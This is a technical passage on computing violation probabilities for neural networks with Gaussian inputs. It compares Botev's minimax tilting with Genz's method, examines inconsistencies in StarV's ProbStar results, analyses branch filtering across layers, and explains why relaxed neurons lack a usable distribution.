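Genz's method draws the early variables without regard to the later constraints. In the example it draws x₁ from everything beyond 2, although large values of x₁ make the condition x₂ ≥ x₁ much harder to meet. Botev keeps the triangular form but shifts the mean of each draw from 0 to a chosen value tₖ, and then reweights the sample to correct for the shift. One sample x now gives the estimate exp ψ(x; t), where

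ψ(x; t) = Σₖ [½tₖ² − tₖxₖ + ln(Φ(uₖ′ − tₖ) − Φ(lₖ′ − tₖ))]

and lₖ′ and uₖ′ are the limits on xₖ given the earlier draws. With every tₖ at zero, this is Genz's product.

The method chooses the shifts t that minimise the largest possible estimate in the region, hence the name "minimax". Because ψ is concave in x and convex in t, there is exactly one solution. The program first tries to find it by setting the derivatives of ψ to zero, and uses a constrained convex solver if the result lies outside the region. It then draws samples with the shifted means and averages their estimates.

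In the example, the best shift for x₁ is about −2.55, which concentrates the draws just above 2. The second variable needs no shift. The table shows the estimate a single sample would produce at several values of x₁.

| Value drawn for x₁ | Genz's estimate | Tilted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5.18 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2.2 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.63 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2.5 | 1.41 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.53 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3.0 | 0.31 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.97 × 10⁻⁴ |

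The true value is 2.59 × 10⁻⁴, so almost any single tilted sample would give an adequate estimate. The tilted estimate starts to fall when x₁ exceeds 2.5, which happens in 8% of tilted draws and 27% of draws with Genz's method.

Tilting also yields a bound that does not depend on luck. If M is the largest estimate that any sample can give, the average cannot exceed M, so neither can the probability. Here M ≈ 2.63 × 10⁻⁴, less than 2% above the truth. Since every estimate lies between 0 and M, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, also gives a sample size that guarantees an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ:

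N = M² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The example needs about 19,000 samples for an error of 1% with 95% confidence. This guarantee does not depend on the observed spread, which can be misleading in Genz's method.

Botev compared the two methods on the same quasi-Monte Carlo points, using 10,000 for the first two rows below and 100,000 for the others. The last two rows give medians over 100 random correlation matrices.

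| Region | Variables | Relative error, Genz | Relative error, tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each variable from ½ to 1, negative correlations | 5 | 0.08% | 0.002% |
| The same | 20 | 37% | 0.03% |
| Each variable above −½ | 100 | 1.00% | 0.17% |
| Each variable above 1 | 100 | 26% | 0.077% |

As a region moves further into the tail, the relative error of tilting normally shrinks towards zero, though in special cases it only stays bounded. The relative error of Genz's method can grow without limit. For regions that are not rare, tilting improves less on Genz's method and takes about 20% longer. Botev found tilting generally reliable up to about 100 variables. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of variables, but Cao and Katzfuss report in *VeccTMVN* that both methods can be adapted so that it grows only linearly.

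The five-variable row is closest to the collision-avoidance networks. Its region has a probability of 2.45 × 10⁻⁶, and both methods compute it to within 0.1% of the correct value, so neither five dimensions nor a probability this small is enough to make them inaccurate.

### More constraints than variables

Unlike these test regions, a star usually violates Botev's assumption that the rows of A are linearly independent, which allows no more rows than variables. One row can carry both a lower and an upper limit, so a five-dimensional input box needs only five rows, but the first ReLU split adds a sixth. Deleting redundant inequalities seldom helps, because the only bounded regions that satisfy the assumption are boxes and their slanted versions, and a typical branch has more faces than those.

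Genz's scheme can be extended to such regions. After the rotation, the rows beyond the n-th contain no new variable. Once the program has drawn x₁ to xₙ₋₁, all the remaining rows set limits on xₙ, and the program uses the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. If these cross, no value of xₙ fits and the sample counts as zero. The average is still unbiased, but draws can again miss the region. For example, if the first row allows x₁ anywhere from −3 to 3, while the other rows together confine it to an interval of width 0.01 near 2, only about one draw in 1,850 contributes to the average. The program can avoid this by using linear programming to find the true range of each variable before drawing it, but it must then solve many more linear programs.

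Software often requires the problem in another form. The routines in the R documentation page *TruncatedNormal package*, which offers minimax tilting as an alternative to Genz's estimator, take a Gaussian vector and a box of limits on its entries. A star can be put in that form by treating the constraint values Cα as the Gaussian vector, with covariance CΣCᵀ. If 50 constraints act on five variables, this covariance is a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 5, which has no inverse, so a routine that needs to invert it will fail.

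A common fix for such matrices is to add a small number to the diagonal. This amounts to adding independent noise to every constraint, and for a thin polytope the effect can be large. For example, a standard Gaussian variable lies between 0 and 10⁻⁶ with probability 4.0 × 10⁻⁷. Writing the two limits as separate constraints and adding 10⁻⁸ to the diagonal raises the computed probability to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 57 times the true value. The noise randomly widens or narrows the gap between the limits, and because the gap is already close to zero, it can widen by much more than it can narrow.

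The StarV paper does not name the method StarV uses, but minimax tilting, Botev's method, is the most likely candidate. Tran's 2025 slides define the restricted Gaussian with a formula almost identical to Botev's, including the two-sided limits, though they omit the condition on the number of rows. The developers also cited Botev's article when they introduced ProbStars in 2023. They cited work by Genz and his co-authors as well, so StarV may instead use a Genz-type routine. Neither the slides nor the StarV paper explains how the program handles the surplus constraints.

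### Two probabilities for the same violation

Whatever the method, the integral gives the mass that the full Gaussian assigns to a polytope. This is the probability that an input lies in the box and causes a violation. The probability of a violation given that the input lies in the box is a different quantity:

P(violation | box) = P(violation and box) / P(box).

The denominator is the input mass, and StarV does not divide by it. Tran and colleagues list sampled estimates beside StarV's figures, but these evidently come from inputs drawn inside the box, since they reach 1.

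| | P2 on 1-6 | P3 on 1-7 | P4 on 1-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation and in the box (StarV) | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.986574 | 0.989244 |
| Input mass | 0.986574 | 0.986574 | 0.989244 |
| Violation given the box | 9.19 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo estimate | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 1 |

Networks 1-7 and 1-9 both fail their properties on every input in the box. The first row shows a slightly higher violation probability for 1-9 only because P4 fixes one input. The violation probability of a network that fails everywhere in the box also falls quickly further below 1 as the number of inputs grows. With each input cut at three standard deviations, it would be 0.763 for 100 inputs and 0.067 for 1,000.

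The appropriate probability depends on what the box represents. If the box marks the situations to which a requirement applies, as in the collision-avoidance properties, the conditional probability is appropriate. If the noise is Gaussian and the box only keeps the computation bounded, the right starting point is the probability before dividing by the box's mass, with the mass outside the box counted as uncertainty. Li and colleagues keep that uncertainty small by starting from a region that holds more than 99.999% of the probability. For five independent inputs, the region must extend about 4.75 standard deviations from the mean in each input.

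### How exact the exact value is

Tran and colleagues describe StarV's exact mode as computing the precise probability of a violation, and they report the results to six significant digits. Five such results are available for P2 on network 1-6. ProbStar's developers published the first in 2023 and the last in 2025. Between those dates, two researchers working on a competing method produced the other three by rerunning the analysis on a MacBook with different numbers of processor cores.

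| Run | Violation probability | Expected hits in 10 million samples |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, 2023 | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 187 |
| Rerun, 8 cores | 1.56 × 10⁻⁵ | 156 |
| Rerun, 4 cores | 6.76 × 10⁻⁶ | 68 |
| Rerun, 1 core | 7.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 72 |
| Developers, 2025, 16 cores | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 91 |

The developers' two values may come from different versions of the program. The reruns are harder to explain, because the largest value is 2.3 times the smallest on the same machine. The number of cores determines which processor handles which branch, but it should not change the branches. It also changes the order of the additions, but in double-precision arithmetic this can alter a sum of 80,621 positive terms by at most about one part in a hundred billion. The most likely cause is therefore the numerical integrals.

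One hypothesis is that tiny errors add up in the 2025 value, which is a sum over 80,621 unsafe sets. If each integral were too large by 10⁻¹⁰, the total would be too large by 8 × 10⁻⁶, nearly the entire published value. An absolute error that small would be negligible in most uses of a Gaussian integral, but here it is about the size of the average term.

The errors would have to have the same sign, though. Independent errors of 10⁻¹⁰ with random signs mostly cancel, so their sum would typically be about √80,621 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.3% of the total. Genz's and Botev's estimators are both unbiased, so neither would produce a consistent excess if the program applied it correctly. Handling the surplus constraints approximately could produce one, as the example with the added diagonal shows, but nothing published confirms that StarV does this.

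A second hypothesis, which doesn't require a common direction, is that a few branches hold most of the probability and their estimates are erratic. When a sampling method covers a region poorly, its estimates tend to be somewhat low on most runs and far too high on a few. The five runs gave three values between 6.8 and 9.1 millionths and two about twice as large, which would fit that pattern, but five runs are too few to establish it.

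In StarV's results for P3, the probabilities of the 500 branches add up to the input mass to six digits, which shows that the integration works well when the probabilities are large. This doesn't rule out small errors of either kind, because an excess of 10⁻¹⁰ in each branch would change the total by only 5 × 10⁻⁸, too little to affect the last printed digit. P2 is a much harder test because it has 160 times as many unsafe sets and a total about 100,000 times smaller.

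The five values also disagree with the Monte Carlo estimate, which is based on 4 violations. A count of 4 is compatible with an expected number between about 1 and 10, so if the sampling was sound, the true probability is at most about 10⁻⁶. Even the lowest of the five values is more than six times that limit. Scatter between runs does not explain the difference, since all five values are too high.

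A constant excess per set cannot explain the gap in both of StarV's runs. In the slower run, spreading the difference between StarV's 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ and the Monte Carlo value of 4 × 10⁻⁷ over 80,621 sets gives an excess of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per set. The faster run, which discards improbable branches as it goes, left only 2,662 unsafe sets but still gave a total of 3.88 × 10⁻⁶. Matching the Monte Carlo value would then require an excess of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per set, about 12 times as large. Either the errors are larger in the more probable branches, or the Monte Carlo estimate is wrong.

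A longer sampling run could settle the matter, as long as it drew from the same Gaussian as the star computation. A billion samples should contain about 9,000 violations if the 2025 value is right, and at most about 1,000 if the earlier sampling was right. The run would take a little over six hours at the speed Tran and colleagues recorded for their ten million samples.

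## Discarding improbable branches, and how the loss adds up over layers

Exact reachability took more than 21 minutes on property P2 and network 1-6, and most of the branches it produced are almost never reached by random inputs. Some of this running time is hard to avoid because the general problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*). StarV's approximate algorithm saves time by discarding every branch whose probability is below a filtering threshold, p_f. It also adds up the probability it discards, so its result is a range for the violation probability.

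### The filter and its bounds

The approximate algorithm works like the exact one, with some extra steps at the end of each layer:

1. Compute the probability of every branch that comes out of the layer.
2. Delete the branches with a probability below p_f, and add their probabilities to a running total D.
3. Pass the remaining branches to the next layer.

At the output, the algorithm intersects the surviving branches with the unsafe region and adds up the probabilities of the intersections. Call this sum Q. Every input in the box belongs either to a surviving branch or to one deleted branch, apart from boundaries with probability zero. The inputs in the deleted branches might all be safe or might all cause violations, so the violation probability p within the box satisfies

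Q ≤ p ≤ Q + D.

If m is the input mass, the violation probability over the whole Gaussian lies between Q and Q + D + (1 − m). StarV reports a lower and an upper bound for the box, and a minimum and a maximum for the whole Gaussian. The minimum always equals the lower bound.

This algorithm, which Tran and colleagues call over-approximate, gives an upper bound on the violation probability, but its sets under-approximate the network's output set. They are the exact pieces that remain after branches are deleted, whereas a relaxation adds points that the network cannot reach. A surviving branch that overlaps the unsafe region therefore proves the network unsafe. If none does, the network may still be unsafe, because a deleted branch could contain violations.

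The two-neuron network from earlier has four branches, with probabilities of 0.351, 0.351, 0.146 and 0.146. With p_f = 0.2, the algorithm deletes the two smaller ones, so D ≈ 0.293. All the violations, apart from a single point, lie in one of the larger branches, so Q is still 0.0043. The bounds for the box are 0.0043 and 0.297, and the upper bound for the whole Gaussian is 0.302. The box's upper bound is nearly 70 times the true value, even though the deleted branches contain almost no violations.

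The range can change abruptly with the threshold. At p_f = 0.1 the algorithm deletes nothing and finds the exact value. At p_f = 0.4 it deletes all four branches, and the range for the box runs from 0 to the input mass, 0.9946.

### Adding up the losses

Splits do not change the total probability, so if Dₖ is the probability deleted after layer k, the surviving branches after that layer have a total probability of

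m − D₁ − D₂ − … − Dₖ.

A deleted branch has no descendants, so no later layer can delete the same inputs again. The losses therefore add without double counting, and their sum D cannot exceed m.

The timing of the deletions makes no difference to D. Descendants are never more probable than the branch they come from. If a branch in the exact result has a probability of at least p_f, so did all its ancestors, and it survives every filter. If its probability is below p_f, the algorithm deletes either the branch itself or one of its ancestors. So if the filter also runs after the last hidden layer,

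D = the total probability of all exact branches that are individually below p_f.

Deleting a branch early thus saves the work of processing its descendants and loses no more precision than deleting them at the end. Adding a layer can split a branch or leave it whole, but it can't merge pieces, so by the formula, the loss D either grows or stays the same when the threshold is fixed.

Suppose every layer splits each branch into two parts, one with 90% of its probability and the other with 10%. The results below are for a starting probability of 1 and p_f = 0.02.

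| Layers | Branches without filtering | Surviving branches | Deleted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 | 0.114 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 13 | 0.341 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 17 | 0.485 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 1 | 0.833 |
| 38 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 0 | 1 |

The jump at layer 17 occurs because 16 equally probable branches reach that layer together and all their descendants fall below the threshold, as does the smaller part of the largest branch. After 38 layers, the algorithm has deleted every branch, and its bounds on the violation probability are 0 and 1.

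Loss comes from discarding branches, though, so a layer that discards none adds no loss. For example, we could insert a layer with identity weights and zero biases after any hidden layer of a ReLU network. The new layer's inputs are already non-negative, so none of its neurons is undecided. The network is one layer deeper, but its branches, their probabilities and D stay the same.

### The 2025 results

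Tran and colleagues ran the filter with p_f = 10⁻⁵ on the same three test cases as the exact algorithm, using 16 processor cores.

| | P2 on 1-6 | P3 on 1-7 | P4 on 1-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output branches, exact | 376,352 | 500 | 471 |
| Output branches, filtered | 4,874 | 190 | 142 |
| Time, exact | 1,287 s | 7.5 s | 7.2 s |
| Time, filtered | 228 s | 6.6 s | 5.4 s |
| Exact violation probability | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.986574 | 0.989244 |
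| Lower bound | 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.984972 | 0.989244 |
| Upper bound | 0.0538 | 0.985307 | 0.989244 |
| Maximum for the whole Gaussian | 0.0673 | 0.998733 | 1 |

For P2, the bounds imply that the algorithm deleted branches with a total probability of 0.053829. Each deleted branch had a probability below 10⁻⁵, so there were at least 5,383 of them. Without the filter, they would have grown into about 371,000 output branches. The 4,874 remaining branches are 1.3% of the number in the exact result, but they hold 94.5% of the input probability.

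A violation is much rarer than landing in a deleted branch. The upper bound is about 5,900 times the exact value, even though, judging by the two runs, violations make up only about one part in 10,000 of the deleted probability. The exact result, if its numerical error is small, is enough to show that fewer than one input in a thousand causes a violation, but the filtered result is not. The lower bound is more informative because it is positive, which agrees with the verdict of unsafe, and includes 43% of the violation probability that the exact run found.

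P3 loses much less probability because its 500 exact branches have an average probability of about 0.002, which is 200 times the threshold. Its two bounds differ by 0.000335. P4 loses less than a millionth, even though it ends with 329 fewer output branches.

But the narrow range for P3 does not contain the exact value, because its upper bound is 0.985307 and the exact algorithm found 0.986574. Every branch in the exact run is unsafe, so the surviving and deleted probabilities should add up to the whole input mass, also 0.986574, but they fall about 0.0013 short. Errors in the numerical integrals could explain this, and so could branches that the program deleted without recording their full probability. In either case, the printed range is not guaranteed to contain the exact value, even though the derivation of the bounds is sound.

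The 2023 results from StarV's developers contain similar discrepancies. Goubault and Putot (2024) list these results beside their own in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*. For P3 on 1-7, the exact algorithm gave 0.9769, which is below the filtered range of 0.9801 to 0.9804. For P4 on 1-9, it gave 0.9892, which is above the filtered range of 0.9796 to 0.98.

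A different calculation of the upper bound would reveal such gaps. The product formula gives the input mass directly. Subtracting the probability of the safe parts of the surviving branches from this mass leaves the probability of everything that is unsafe or deleted, which equals Q + D with perfect arithmetic. For P3, no surviving branch has a safe part, so the calculation gives 0.986574, which agrees with the exact result. Comparing the two upper bounds would test for lost probability with little extra computation, though it would not detect every integration error.

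### Nine networks with the same depth

The 2023 experiments applied P2 to nine networks with the same layer sizes, using the same input box, Gaussian and threshold of 10⁻⁵ for each. The table lists the networks in order of the exact algorithm's running time.

| Network | Exact time | Filtered time | Exact violation probability | Filtered range | Deleted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-3 | 419 s | 140 s | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.033 | 0.033 |
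| 3-1 | 1,086 s | 203 s | 0.0445 | 0.0305 to 0.073 | 0.042 |
| 1-6 | 1,424 s | 207 s | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 4-1 | 1,871 s | 305 s | 0.0023 | 0.0010 to 0.072 | 0.071 |
| 2-2 | 2,103 s | 299 s | 0.0354 | 0.0195 to 0.094 | 0.075 |
| 3-7 | 2,598 s | 331 s | 0.0040 | 0.0023 to 0.075 | 0.073 |
| 4-7 | 3,408 s | 419 s | 0.0410 | 0.0208 to 0.108 | 0.087 |
| 2-9 | 4,561 s | 505 s | 0.0010 | 0.0003 to 0.107 | 0.107 |
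| 3-6 | 5,224 s | 452 s | 0.0336 | 0.0208 to 0.107 | 0.086 |

The deleted probability varies by a factor of more than three, so depth alone can't determine it. It rises almost steadily with the exact algorithm's running time, a rough measure of how many branches a network has, as expected if the loss comes from splitting the input set into many small pieces. The violation probability has no clear connection with the width of the range. Networks 5-3 and 3-1 have ranges of similar width, but their violation probabilities differ by a factor of more than 20 million.

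The exact value always lies in the lowest third of the range, and for five of the nine networks it lies in the lowest 3%. Scaling up the lower bound, on the assumption that deleted inputs cause violations as often as the others, would still underestimate the exact value, because the surviving branches are not a representative sample. In the 2023 values, the violation rate is higher among deleted inputs for all nine networks, by factors from about 4 to 100, with a median of 10. For network 2-2, about 2% of the surviving probability belongs to violations, compared with about 21% of the deleted probability. One possible reason is that the network's function bends more often near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which would make the branches there smaller.

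### The missing depth experiment

No published ProbStar experiment appears to vary a network's depth while keeping everything else fixed. The rocket lander's controllers have one fewer hidden layer than the collision-avoidance networks, but they also differ in width, inputs and properties.

The closest substitute is a feedback loop, in which each time step passes the system's state through the same controller again, so a longer run resembles a deeper network. Tran's 2025 slides give probability ranges for a cruise-control system over 10, 20 and 30 steps, with widths of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁴. The slides don't include the threshold the runs used or the cause of the width, and the values themselves look doubtful. The property is that the car comes too close at some step up to the limit and stays too close for the next five. If this happens within 20 steps, it also happens within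 30, so its probability cannot fall as the limit rises. Yet the reported probability falls from 0.019 to about 0.012, so either the runs differed in some other way or at least one of the ranges is wrong. For another cruise-control property, in the StarV paper, both ends of the range are 0.9512 at 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps, so the range does not visibly widen.

Printing the deleted probability for each layer would show directly where a network loses precision. The program already has to add up this probability, and no new networks would be needed. Training networks of different depths for the same task would be less conclusive, because training would also change how finely each network splits its inputs.

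### The price of filtering

Tran and colleagues report that filtering makes verification up to ten times faster. In the 2023 results for P2, the speedup ranged from 3 times for network 5-3 to nearly 12 times for network 3-6. In the 2025 results, the speedup for network 1-6 was 5.6 times, although the filter reduced the number of output branches by a factor of 77.

Much of the difference probably comes from the extra integrals. The exact algorithm can compute probabilities at the end, and only for the branches that overlap the unsafe region. The filter requires a probability for every intermediate branch, including those it deletes, and Tran and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of computation. When there are few branches to delete, computing the extra integrals can take more time than the deletions save. For P3 on network 1-7, filtering increased the running time in 2023 from 3.6 to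 4.7 seconds. In 2025, it reduced the time by only about 12%.

A program could avoid some of these integrals. A branch that a layer does not split keeps its old probability. When a layer does split a branch, the program can compute the probability of one part and subtract it from the branch's total to get the other, though this is inaccurate if the other part's probability is very small. When the predicate variables are independent, a box around a branch gives a quick upper limit on its probability. If that limit is below p_f, the program can delete the branch and add the limit to D, which makes the range slightly wider.

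Filtering also limits memory use. Each branch that survives a filter has a probability of at least p_f, and these probabilities sum to at most m, so no more than m/p_f branches can survive. With five inputs and p_f = 10⁻⁵, the limit is 98,657 branches, however many neurons the network has. The number of branches can exceed this limit while the algorithm is splitting them within a layer.

The full test of the unsafe collision-avoidance networks comprised 90 queries across P2, P3 and P4 and took roughly 24 hours on 16 cores. Queries averaged about 16 minutes each but ranged from 5 seconds to 2 hours.

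A higher threshold saves more time but can make the result useless. In the 2023 results for the rocket lander, with p_f = 10⁻⁵, the upper bounds for four combinations of network and property were between 0.016 and 0.105. The exact algorithm found violation probabilities below 10⁻⁷ in all four. Li and colleagues ran the same four combinations with p_f = 10⁻³ and got ranges 0.36 to 0.83 wide. These widths may include the probability outside the input box, but that probability is only about 0.024 for nine inputs cut off at three standard deviations. Raising the threshold by a factor of 100 therefore made the ranges roughly 8 to 22 times wider.

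A user can calculate a threshold p_f that keeps the loss below a chosen limit. Each deleted branch would have produced at least one branch in the exact result, so D is less than p_f multiplied by the number of exact branches. For P2 on network 1-6, p_f = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ would guarantee a loss below 0.001. However, the number of exact branches is unknown until the exact algorithm has run, and a threshold this low might save little time. A user can instead start with a high threshold and lower it until the range is narrow enough, but each run then repeats much of the previous one. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) avoids choosing a threshold by keeping every branch, with bounds on its probability, and always splitting the one whose bounds are furthest apart.

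## Why a relaxed neuron has no known distribution

Tools that only give a yes/no verdict can avoid splitting. They replace each undecided ReLU with a convex region that contains its graph, and continue with a single star. This relaxation keeps every input, whereas StarV's filter discards some. However, it no longer determines a single output for each input, which a probability calculation requires.

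### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a neuron's argument z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. Over this range, the graph of the ReLU runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with these three corners. A new predicate variable β stands for the neuron's output and has to satisfy three inequalities:

β ≥ 0, β ≥ z and β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

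The third constraint describes the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). Since z = cᵢ + Vᵢα, all three constraints are linear in α and β, so the result is still a star. Its basis matrix gains a column for β, and the neuron's row becomes zero except for a 1 in that column.

For a neuron whose input z ranges over [−3, 3], the inequalities are β ≥ 0, β ≥ z and β ≤ (z + 3)/2. At either end of the range, they allow only the correct output. They are loosest at z = 0, where β can be anything from 0 to 1.5 although the ReLU outputs 0.

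Relaxing k undecided neurons adds k variables and 3k inequalities to the star, while splitting them exactly can produce up to 2ᵏ branches. When Tran and colleagues ran NNV on all 45 collision-avoidance networks, relaxation cut the time for property P3 from 1,371 to 52 seconds, and for P4 from 470 to 19 seconds. But it failed to prove P4 for 10 of the 42 networks that satisfy it, and it did slightly worse on P3.

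### No Gaussian fits the new variable

A ProbStar needs a Gaussian over all its predicate variables, and for β there is none to use.

In the two-neuron network from earlier, the arguments z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ both range over [−3, 3]. If we ignore the box, z₁ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.745. The true output of the first neuron is therefore 0 half the time, and otherwise follows the positive half of that Gaussian. The inputs determine this output completely, so it has no randomness of its own.

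The relaxation drops the function that connects the neuron's input to its output. Any other activation function whose graph stays inside the triangle, such as the chord, would give the same relaxed star. With the ReLU, the neuron's output is at least 1 when z₁ ≥ 1, which has probability 0.09. With the chord, it is at least 1 when z₁ ≥ −1, which has probability 0.91. Both probabilities are consistent with the same relaxed star, so the correct one cannot be calculated from the star alone.

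Suppose a program gave β a standard Gaussian distribution anyway, independent of z, where z is a standard Gaussian restricted to values between −3 and 3. The three inequalities would then hold with probability 0.285, even though every input satisfies them when β is the neuron's real output. The star would therefore lose more than 70% of its probability at this layer.

Rescaling would restore the total, but the probabilities of some outputs would still be too low and others too high. In the two-neuron network, the second output is y₂ = β₁ + β₂. It is 0 or less whenever both neurons are inactive, which has probability 0.351 within the box. In the relaxed star, y₂ ≤ 0 requires β₁ = β₂ = 0, and any Gaussian with a density gives that probability zero. The first output, y₁ = β₁ − β₂, never falls below −2 in the real network. The relaxed star extends down to −2.5, so the same Gaussian assigns a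 positive probability to outputs below −2.1, which cannot occur. Changing the mean or correlation would not remove either error. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the violation probability.

### Integrating over the inputs alone

The relaxed star does contain reliable information about each input. For a given α, the inequalities confine β to an interval that includes the neuron's real output. If none of the permitted values leads to a violation, the input is safe. If all of them do, the input is certainly a violation. Let A be the set of inputs for which at least one permitted value gives an unsafe output, and B the set for which every permitted value does. Then

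P(α ∈ B) ≤ p ≤ P(α ∈ A).

Only α needs a distribution here, and the Gaussian supplies it.

In the two-neuron network, let the inputs be uniform over the box and let the violation be y₁ ≤ −2. Its true probability is zero, because it requires x₂ = 1. The relaxation permits y₁ to be as low as max(0, z₁) − (z₂ + 3)/2, and this is at most −2 when

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and 3x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1.

Within the box, these inequalities define a triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (2, 1). The triangle's area is 0.5 and the box's is 8, so the upper bound is 0.0625. This bound is valid but well above the true probability of zero.

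Finding A means eliminating every β from the inequalities, which can produce an enormous number of new ones. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, avoid this with linear functions. Existing verification methods can find two linear functions of the input, g_L and g_U, that enclose a score g (for an image classifier, the lead of the correct class over a rival). Since g_L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ g_U(x), it follows that

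P(g_L(X) > 0) ≤ P(g(X) > 0) ≤ P(g_U(X) > 0).

If X is Gaussian and g_L(x) = aᵀx + b, the left-hand side is Φ((aᵀμ + b)/√(aᵀΣa)). The program uses no polytopes and takes almost no extra time. When Weng and colleagues required the correct class with 99.99% probability instead of certainty in their experiments, they certified perturbations up to 78.9% larger for small networks and 32.8% larger for large ones.

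A single linear function bounds the neuron from below less tightly than the triangle's two lower edges do. In the example, using only β₁ ≥ 0 leaves the condition x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and gives an upper bound of 0.25. Using only β₁ ≥ z₁ leaves the other condition and gives 0.33, while using both gives 0.0625. The linear functions are also valid only in the region for which the program computed them. Because a Gaussian is unbounded, the probability outside that region has to count as uncertain, as it does outside StarV's input box.

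Relaxation can still serve a more limited purpose, which is to check whole branches. If a branch's relaxed output set does not overlap the unsafe region, the branch adds nothing to the violation probability. If the set lies inside the unsafe region, the branch adds its full probability, which the program computes from α alone. This could narrow the ranges that StarV's filter produces, because a quick relaxed run might prove many of the deleted branches safe. But Tran and colleagues list relaxation only among StarV's methods for yes/no verification.

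### Probabilistic zonotopes

Another sound approach gives the new variable a range and assumes nothing else about it. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, do this with zonotopes, the simpler sets whose variables only have to stay between −1 and 1. For an undecided neuron, they write the output as

λz − λl/2 − (λl/2)ε, with λ = u/(u − l),

where ε is a new variable between −1 and 1. For the range [−3, 3], this is 0.5z + 0.75 + 0.75ε. The permitted region is now a parallelogram whose upper edge is the triangle's chord and whose lower edge is a parallel line through the origin. It always has twice the triangle's area, and it includes negative outputs, which a ReLU cannot produce.

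A probabilistic zonotope describes each input variable by a set of intervals, each with a probability. With two intervals, for example, x₂ lies between −1 and 0 with probability ½ and between 0 and 1 with probability ½, but its distribution within each interval is unspecified. The variable ε gets a single interval, from −1 to 1, with probability 1. This allows any distribution on that interval and any dependence on the inputs, including the true distribution and dependence.

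Goubault and colleagues tested the method on the same two-neuron network. The lower bound on P(y₁ ≤ −2) was always 0, which is the true value. The table shows the upper bound.

| Pieces per input | Uniform inputs | Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | not given |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.067 |

The bound for uniform inputs stalls at 0.25, and the reason is visible in the formula for the output. Write ε₃ and ε₄ for the variables that the two neurons add. Then

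y₁ = −x₂ + 0.75ε₃ − 0.75ε₄.

The last two terms can lower y₁ by as much as 1.5, so y₁ ≤ −2 remains possible whenever x₂ is at least 0.5. A quarter of the inputs have x₂ ≥ 0.5. With 100 pieces, 26 contain such a point, and with 1,000 pieces, 251 do. Adding pieces only reduces the rounding at the edge. With Gaussian inputs, the limit is the probability that x₂ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above its mean, about 0.066.

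The 1.5 stays the same however finely the pieces describe the inputs, because the program derived it from the range [−3, 3], which comes from the whole input box. The relaxation would be far more accurate on a smaller set. For instance, if x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, neither argument can be negative, so both neurons are active and neither needs to be relaxed. The same group's Dempster-Shafer zonotopes are based on relaxing each piece separately.

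The limit of 0.25 is also four times the 0.0625 obtained from the triangle, because the parallelogram permits more values. The gap does not come from how the two methods treat probability. If ε may depend on the input in any way, then in the worst case it takes its most harmful value for every input, so a violation occurs exactly when some permitted value causes one.

### How the error grows with depth

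A neuron with range [l, u] adds a term of size −lu/(2(u − l)) in either direction. This is at most one eighth of the width of the range, with equality when the range is symmetric about zero. The next layer multiplies the term by its weights and combines it with the terms from other neurons. For example, fifty undecided neurons with range [−3, 3] and weights of size 0.2 can shift an argument in the next layer by 50 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 7.5.

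The wider ranges also create new errors, because a neuron that is really decided may appear undecided. The two-neuron network shows this if its hidden layer is repeated, with the same weights and a ReLU after each layer. These are the ranges of the arguments:

| Hidden layer | Neuron | Exact | Triangle relaxation | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
| 1 | second | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 | −3 to 3 |
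| 2 | first | −2 to 2 | −2.5 to 2.5 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | second | 0 to 4 | 0 to 5 | −2 to 5 |
| 3 | first | −4 to 0 | −5 to 1.25 | −5.5 to 3.18 |
| 3 | second | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6.75 | −1.93 to 6.75 |

In the real network, the second neuron of layer 2 is never negative, and layer 3 has no undecided neurons. The zonotope method treats every neuron as undecided and adds a term for each. The triangle relaxation correctly treats the second neuron as decided in layers 2 and 3, but it unnecessarily relaxes the first neuron of layer 3.

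The probability bounds get worse along with the ranges. The second neuron of layer 2 can never have a negative argument, but under the Gaussian used earlier for this network, the zonotope's upper bound on the probability of one is 0.5. The first neuron of layer 3 can never have a positive argument, but the upper bound for that event is about 0.99.

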